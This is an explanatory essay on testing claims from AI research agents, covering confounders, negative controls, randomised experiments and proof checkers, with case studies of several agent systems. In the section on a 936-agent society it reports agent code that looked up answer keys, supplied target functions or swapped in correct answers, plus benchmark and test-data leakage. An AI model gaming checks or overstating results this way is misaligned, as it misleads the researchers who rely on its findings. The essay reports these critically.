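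Letting the agents discuss their work doesn't solve this. When Gao and Xiao gave their agents written reviews from other AI agents, 42% changed how they measured something, but the spread of results stayed about the same. After the agents then read the five top-rated reports, the spread within some methods fell by 80–99%, mostly because the agents copied what they had read. Among those measuring trading volume, 87% of the agents using dollars switched to shares and 68% of those using shares switched to dollars, with no analytical reason for either change. It is better to keep the agents apart until they have finished, then compare their code to find where their analyses differ. Even then, they all use the same dataset, so a fluke or measurement error in it can mislead all of them.

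## Testing hypotheses on new data and in experiments

Finding an error in the dataset itself requires data from another source, or an experiment in which researchers change one variable and observe the effect.

### What each test can rule out

Suppose a tool searches a health survey and reports that people who take painkillers every day have more trouble sleeping. The table lists four tests of that claim, from the cheapest to the most expensive.

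| Test | Errors it can catch | Errors it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Rerun the code | Invented or miscopied numbers | Mistakes in the code, flukes |
| Repeat the analysis on held-out rows | Flukes | Confounders, bad measurements, a biased sample |
| Repeat it on a dataset collected elsewhere | Peculiarities of one survey or laboratory | Confounders present in both places |
| Change the supposed cause in an experiment | Confounders, reverse causation | Flukes in the experiment, a wrong explanation of a real effect |

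The easiest test is to rerun the original analysis, but this is often impossible. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Research Agents*, examined 24 automated research systems, most of them built for AI research. Developers had released the code for 83% of the systems, but had released the random seeds or logs needed to reproduce a run for only 38%. Rerunning the same code also repeats any mistakes in it, so it is better for a second person or agent to write the analysis again from its description.

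Held-out rows are good for exposing flukes. If painkillers and sleep were unrelated, a link found by chance would have about a 2.5% chance of being significant in the same direction in rows the search had never used. But the held-out people answered the same questions in the same survey, so their answers can share its biases. The Covid-19 models that had learned to recognise hospitals did well on held-out X-rays, and the problem appeared only when they were tested on images from elsewhere.

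A failure in a second dataset is harder to interpret. The first result may have been a fluke, or the second survey may have worded its question differently or had too few people to detect the effect.

### A confounder that more data cannot remove

Suppose the first three tests all support the painkiller claim. A confounder could still explain it. Long-term pain is an obvious candidate, because it can both make people take painkillers and keep them awake. Here are invented figures for 1,000 people:

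| Group | Trouble sleeping: daily painkiller users | Trouble sleeping: others |
|---|---|---|
| Long-term pain | 200 of 400 (50%) | 50 of 100 (50%) |
| No long-term pain | 20 of 100 (20%) | 80 of 400 (20%) |
| Everyone | 220 of 500 (44%) | 130 of 500 (26%) |

Painkiller users are 18 percentage points more likely to have trouble sleeping, but the difference vanishes among people with pain and among people without it. It appears in the bottom row because 80% of the users have long-term pain, compared with 20% of the others, and pain raises the rate of trouble sleeping from 20% to 50%:

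difference = (0.8 − 0.2) × (0.5 − 0.2) = 0.18

The number of people doesn't appear in this calculation, so a bigger survey would still give 18 points. It would only narrow the margin of error, from about 6 points either way with 1,000 people to 0.6 with 100,000. The result is correct as a description and can be used to predict who sleeps badly, but it would mislead someone deciding whether to stop taking painkillers.

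Comparing people within each group solves the problem if the survey recorded pain accurately. If it recorded the wrong answer for one person in five, the group labelled as having pain would include some people without it, who would make up a larger share of the non-users than of the users. Within each labelled group, painkiller users would still be 13 percentage points more likely to have trouble sleeping. Researchers could truthfully report that they had adjusted for pain even though most of the confounding remained.

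The table also fits another explanation. Taking painkillers too often can cause headaches. If the pills had caused the long-term pain in this survey, and the pain then kept people awake, the 18 points would be a real effect of the pills, and comparing people within the groups would hide it. Fa and Culjak (2026), in *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments*, cite the computer scientist Judea Pearl for the general rule that causal conclusions rest on assumptions about how the data arose, which can't be tested with the same correlations.

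*Accelerating Social Science Research via Agentic Hypothesization and Experimentation* (Sengupta, Marini and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from speeches in the US Congress. An earlier program had identified the phrase "I ask unanimous consent" as a marker of Republican speakers, with a p-value below 0.001. But politicians use the phrase to speed up routine business, which the majority party controls, and 95% of the speeches came from sessions with a Republican majority. The pattern would also hold in held-out speeches from the same sessions. The paper's system, ExperiGen, uses one agent to propose hypotheses and another to test them. Its agents found the same link, then checked whether it depended on the session. Once they accounted for the session, the link disappeared, and in sessions with a Democratic majority it reversed.

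Checks like this can rule out only the explanations that someone thinks of and has data on. ExperiGen also studied an online forum where people reward comments that change their minds. The first comment on a post succeeded 19.9% of the time, compared with 9.5% for later ones. This advantage remained after the agents accounted for comment quality and whether the poster was still reading. Fast repliers could still differ from slow ones in other ways, such as picking the posts they find easiest to answer.

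The written conclusions from that run also need to be read with care. According to one step of the log, success fell steadily with time, with no best moment to reply, but in the final hypothesis the best moment is between 30 minutes and two hours.

### Reverse causation and negative controls

Sometimes the supposed effect is the cause. People who take sleeping pills sleep worse than people who don't, mainly because bad sleepers are the ones who take them. In the sleep example, depression could cause insomnia, insomnia could cause depression, or both, and a survey that measures the two on the same day can't show which.

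Following people over time helps. Researchers could start with people who sleep well, record who is depressed, and count how many in each group have trouble sleeping a year later. Since everyone sleeps well at the start, the depression recorded then can't be the result of ongoing trouble sleeping. An illness could still cause both, with depression appearing first and sleeplessness later.

A negative control is a test that should find nothing if the causal claim is right. Suppose people who take a vitamin supplement sleep better. The user could check whether they also wear seat belts more often. A vitamin can't affect seat belt use, so a link would suggest that supplement users are more careful or better off in general, which could also explain why they sleep better. The user can also replace the supposed cause with something that couldn't have the effect. If people who own a bottle of the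 supplement but have never opened it sleep as well as those who take it, the pills probably aren't responsible.

Finding nothing in a negative control is only mildly reassuring, because a confounder such as money might affect sleep a lot and seat belt use hardly at all. But an agent can run several of these tests in minutes. The user should choose the controls before seeing any results, because it is easy to dismiss a failed control afterwards as a bad choice.

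### What an experiment adds

In a randomised experiment, researchers assign the treatment by chance. Suppose 1,000 people, half of them with long-term pain, agree to take a daily painkiller or not based on a coin toss. On average, half of each group will then have pain, and the earlier calculation becomes (0.5 − 0.5) × 0.3 = 0. Randomising also balances income, age and every unrecorded factor on average, which makes it much more powerful than adjusting. The experiment on AutoDiscovery's battery lead would work the same way.

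A good experiment also needs the right comparison. Mitchener and colleagues gave Kosmos data on cooled mouse brains from a study whose original team had already designed such a comparison, using three groups of mice. In two groups, the researchers switched on brain cells that lower body temperature. They let one of these groups cool to about 22 °C and kept the other at 36 °C. Only the mice that cooled had smaller brain injuries than the control group, so the protection depended on the cold. If every treated mouse had been allowed to cool, no analysis could have separated the effect of the cold from the effect of switching on the cells.

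Experiments can mislead too. Fa and Culjak quote the statistician Ronald Fisher's view that no isolated experiment, however significant, is enough to demonstrate a natural phenomenon. The measurements may also be wrong. A-Lab, a robotic laboratory, was reported to have made dozens of new inorganic compounds, but according to Ding and colleagues, later scrutiny raised doubts about how its products had been identified.

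### Whether refutation can keep up

Fa and Culjak argue that agents now produce claims faster than anyone can test them. They contrast this with software, where an agent can run its program, see it fail and fix it, so each round removes some wrong versions. An agent that keeps analysing a survey only produces more analyses of the same answers, and without new measurements the number of plausible explanations tends to grow.

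They demonstrated this with two agents and the 2017–2018 health survey. One had to find evidence that people with more vitamin D in their blood have fewer symptoms of depression, and the other had to find no link. Both had to use defensible methods, and both succeeded. On a questionnaire scored from 0 to 27, the first reported that symptoms were 0.045 points lower for every 10 units of vitamin D (p = 0.0006). The second reported a p-value of 0.855.

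The two results conflict less than those p-values suggest. The second agent gave its estimate per unit. For 10 units, it is 0.005 points higher, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.05 lower to 0.06 higher. The first agent's estimate lies inside that interval, so the second analysis, which was less precise, could not rule out the effect the first one found. That effect is tiny in any case. The demonstration still supports the argument, because a reader who saw either report alone would probably draw the wrong conclusion.

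Fa and Culjak propose that any claim an agent makes without an experiment should come with the best attempt to refute it. The agent would suggest other explanations and run the checks most likely to reveal whether the result came from a confounder, a biased sample, a bad measurement or an arbitrary choice. Journals would require a package that reruns the analysis, and reviewers would use agents to try to refute the main claim. The claim would count as a hypothesis until an experiment confirmed it.

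An agent can refute claims as well as make them with little effort, so the problem arguably solves itself. Fa and Culjak agree with much of this. They say researchers used to skip such checks because the checks took time, but no longer have that excuse.

There is good evidence that agents can find mistakes in an analysis. *DiscoveryAgent* (Queen, Ciucă and colleagues, 2026) describes a research system that saves every step so that separate audit agents can trace each claim to its code and data. When the researchers inserted errors into the records, an audit agent found them with an F1 score of 96.5%. In a study with human reviewers, the share of reported problems that matched inserted errors was nine times as high for those with an audit agent as for those with only the paper and code. Inserted errors may be easier to find than natural ones, but the agents also caught a real error, in which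 the system had gained access to the test data while building a model. The researchers returned to an earlier saved state, blocked that access and ran the work again.

The reply is much weaker for errors that the existing data can't reveal. If the health survey had never asked about pain, an agent could test the painkiller claim repeatedly without finding out why it was misleading. Collecting the missing information, or running a trial, costs about as much as before. The testing system POPPER has the same limit because, as Fa and Culjak point out, all its tests analyze existing databases.

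When refutation is easy, agents can also reject true claims. The second vitamin D agent was in effect told to refute a claim, and it did so by finding an analysis too imprecise to detect the effect. An agent that can try 100 models will usually find one in which a real effect isn't significant. The critic should therefore state in advance what result would count against the claim, and show that its test could have detected an effect of the reported size.

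Fa and Culjak expect the gap to be temporary, because agents with access to automated laboratories will be able to design and run the experiments themselves. That would remove much of the delay in experiments on yeast, but little of it in studies of what happens to people over twenty years.

### Checking by running the code

The largest trial of agents checking one another ran for twelve weeks in 2026 (Maier, 2026, *A Society of 936 AI Scientists*). Thirty-five human laboratories set up 936 agents with hardware, budgets and research topics. The agents wrote 936 studies, reviewed one another's work and founded a journal. Most of the studies were experiments on small language models, so other agents could check the results by running code.

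The journal's referees read only the text of each paper. They produced 1,408 reviews for less than four cents each, and the reviews were of little use. The referees found the flaw in 11 of 16 flawed drafts, but they raised the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected versions because those versions openly described the weakness. Authors who admitted a limitation therefore fared hardly better than those who hid it.

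Reading the code was much more effective. When the referees stopped working because credit had run out, the agent editing the journal opened the code of three waiting papers. Within 15 minutes it had found a serious problem in each:

- One program looked up the answer key.
- One gave the model the functions it was supposed to discover.
- One replaced failed attempts with the correct answer.

Less than two minutes after the editor posted a warning, another agent checked its own paper and found that benchmark answers had leaked into it. Without the leak, accuracy fell from 91.7% to 64.6% and the result was no longer statistically significant, so the agent withdrew the paper.

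Another agent turned 276 of the referees' criticisms into programs and ran them on the saved data. Of the 156 criticisms that referees had called major, 77 overturned the paper's main conclusion, as did 24 of the 120 they had called minor. The labels were therefore some guide to how serious a problem was, but a user who ignored every minor criticism would have missed almost a quarter of those that overturned a main conclusion.

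Running code helped less with interpreting results. Of 552 abstracts that reported no significant effect, 68% presented this as proof that there was no effect, the same mistake a reader might make with the second vitamin D result. Some agents mistook technical faults for findings. One plotted thousands of error messages from an overloaded service as a "collapse" in a model's ability to improve itself.

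These results probably make checking by code look more powerful than it would be in other fields. Running the program again repeats the experiment when the subject is a language model, but in a study of sleep it only repeats the calculations. Many of the agents also used the same family of models, and Maier reports that they shared blind spots.

### Four systems that reached a test

Few discovery systems test their ideas against external evidence. Of the nine systems in Ding and colleagues' sample that ran the whole cycle from idea to result on their own, only one had its results externally validated within the cycle, and it predates language-model agents. The table compares four systems that reached some kind of test. A success rate is most informative when the system tested everything it proposed, and least informative when its developers picked the example.

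| System | Proposed | Tested | Who chose | What held up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adam, a yeast robot | 20 hypotheses | All 20 | The program | 12 or 19, depending on the account |
| Kosmos | Three or four reports per run | 102 statements, and seven highlighted findings | The developers | 81 statements, and all seven findings on reanalysis |
| ExperiGen, on web forms | A series of hypotheses | One, in a live trial | The developers and a company | The new form got 4.4 times as many sign-ups |
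| Anthropic's agents | 3,500 candidates, cut to 20 | One family, in the published results | The agents, within a group of enzymes that scientists picked | The pattern exists, but its function is unknown |

**Adam** succeeded the robot that Muggleton and Zauner described. It had to find the genes for 13 enzymes that yeast was known to make. It searched for genes that encode each enzyme in other organisms, such as rats, and then for similar genes in yeast. Like the earlier robot, it tested each candidate by growing yeast without that gene, and it measured growth by how cloudy the cultures became.

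Sparkes, Aubrey and colleagues (2010) report in *Towards Robot Scientists for autonomous scientific discovery* that the experiments confirmed 12 of the 20 hypotheses. The researchers verified three of these by hand and found support for six more in the literature. Ross King, one of Adam's builders, writes instead in Scientific American's *Rise of the Robo Scientists* that Adam confirmed all 20, of which seven were already known, 12 were new and one appeared to be wrong. The 12 in the 2010 paper may therefore have been the number of new hypotheses, not the number confirmed. King also wrote, two years after the results came out, that he knew of no outside group that had tried to reproduce them.

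Both rates are high, probably because a similar gene in another organism is a strong clue. In the one apparent error, removing a gene changed the yeast's growth as Adam had predicted, but the gene also helps regulate metabolism, and losing that regulation could produce the same change. Adam's model of yeast didn't include that kind of regulation, so Adam couldn't generate that alternative explanation. The experiment showed that the gene affects growth, but not whether it encodes the enzyme.

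Scientists checked statements from Kosmos reports and found that 47 of 55 from data analysis were accurate, as were 23 of 28 from the literature and 11 of 19 interpretations that combined the two. The lower rate for interpretations is unlikely to be due to chance (p-value about 0.02), although statements from the same report aren't fully independent. The scientists analysed the data themselves or searched the literature, so they could find coding errors and unsupported claims but not a confounder in the data.

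Mitchener and colleagues also present seven discoveries, each supported by a domain expert's separate analysis. Three match findings that human researchers had already made but that Kosmos hadn't read during the run. These three are more convincing because Kosmos and the human researchers reached them separately. The developers chose which findings to present, so we can't infer a success rate from the seven.

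Working with a large consumer brand, Sengupta and colleagues used ExperiGen to find out what makes visitors fill in a form on the brand's website. ExperiGen's agents began with the form's position on the page and gradually narrowed the search to its appearance. They concluded that horizontally centred forms with a soft shadow get 3.8 times as many sign-ups. The researchers registered this hypothesis in advance, then sent half the visitors at random to a page with the new design. The new page received about 15,100 sign-ups, compared with 3,400 for the old one, an increase of 344%.

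Chance can't plausibly explain a gap that large, and randomising rules out the possibility that the better forms happened to be on more popular pages. But the trial compared two whole designs, so it can't show whether the centring, the shadow or some other difference caused the gap. In the earlier data, centring alone was associated with only a modest increase in sign-ups, from 0.78% of visitors to 0.97%. One success also doesn't show how many of ExperiGen's other hypotheses would hold up in a trial. Five professors had rated a sample of ten hypotheses about persuasion, and 76% of their ratings recommended pursuing the idea, but those ratings can't establish whether the hypotheses are true.

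In September 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced that agents running its model Claude had found a new enzyme system in viruses that infect bacteria. The enzymes are reverse transcriptases, which copy RNA into DNA. About 950 agents worked for 21 hours. *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, by Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues, reports that the agents surveyed 1.9 billion groups of similar proteins. According to The Express Tribune's *Anthropic says Claude discovered novel enzyme system* (2026), they identified 3,500 candidate systems and narrowed them to 20 for further study.

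In one family, the gene for the enzyme sits beside a partner gene and a row of repeated stretches of DNA, each about 200 letters long. The agents found the repeats by examining the sequences directly. A program that searches only for listed features could have missed them. During infection of *Staphylococcus* bacteria, the repeats were highly active and appeared as separate units. Yoon and colleagues suggest that the repeats produce a set of RNAs that direct the enzyme, but this remains a hypothesis because nobody yet knows what the system does.

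Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system* (2026) says that Claude had "only high-level direction from our scientists". Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic's Wet Lab and the Disputed Claude Enzyme Claim* (2026) points out that human scientists did all the laboratory work. Some biologists objected to the word "discovery". MIT Technology Review's *When can we say AI made a scientific discovery?* (2026) quotes one who wrote that finding a strange cluster of genes and repeats is often easier than working out what it does.

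A second dispute is about who found the pattern first. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said his team had studied the enzymes for four years and had already discovered it. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports that the team had been sharing its research with Claude. Mestre wondered whether Anthropic had learned from those conversations. Anthropic denies that it did, according to *Biologists Push Back on Anthropic's Claim* (2026), and Mestre has stopped using Claude.

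The answer affects the strength of the evidence as well as who gets credit. If the agents and the Copenhagen team found the same pattern separately, each result supports the other, much as the three matching Kosmos findings do. If information passed from one to the other, the agreement is weaker evidence. Either way, anyone can check the sequences for the repeats, so the pattern's existence is the safest part of the claim. Duede and Friedman, in *Epistemic Gaps and the Attribution of (AI) Discovery*, reject the view that a system must have humanlike understanding to count as a discoverer, but settling that question wouldn't show what the enzyme does.

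An outside test would help with both disputes. In another Anthropic project, Claude designed proteins that attach to chosen targets. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders* reports that two independent firms made and tested the designs.

### Why a proof is different

In mathematics, a proof checker such as Lean can determine whether a proof written in a formal language is correct by checking that every step follows from the axioms and earlier steps. Ding and colleagues call such a checker "sound" and "deterministic", meaning that it doesn't accept invalid proofs and gives the same result every time it checks the same proof.

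If a model writes 10,000 proposed proofs and 9,999 are wrong, a proof checker rejects those, and the one it accepts is as certain as if it had been the first attempt. But if a model tests 10,000 false hypotheses on a survey at the 0.05 threshold, about 500 will pass, so a user who sees a p-value needs to know how many hypotheses the model tested.

Checking is also fast in mathematics. *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik and colleagues, 2026) contrasts mathematics, where a check costs almost nothing, with biomedicine, where each test is slow, expensive and only partly informative. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* reports that most recent AI discoveries have come in fields where verification is relatively fast. By then, AI models were solving several Erdős problems, a famous collection of mathematical questions, each month. A model may be just as good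 at generating ideas in biology, but many more of its wrong ideas will survive there, so its success in mathematics doesn't show that its claims about disease are equally reliable.

The checker verifies only the formal statement it is given. If that statement leaves out a condition or defines a term wrongly, the proof can be valid and still not answer the intended question. A person therefore has to read the statement and its definitions, but not the thousands of lines of proof.

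A proof does not show that its axioms describe the world. A theorem prover can establish that Kepler's law follows from Newton's laws under certain assumptions, but only observations can show how closely real planets follow it. A program may be able to check some steps of an empirical claim completely, such as the algebra, while other steps need new measurements. For the painkiller claim, a program could verify that 220 of 500 is 44%, but finding out whether stopping the pills helps anyone sleep would require a trial.
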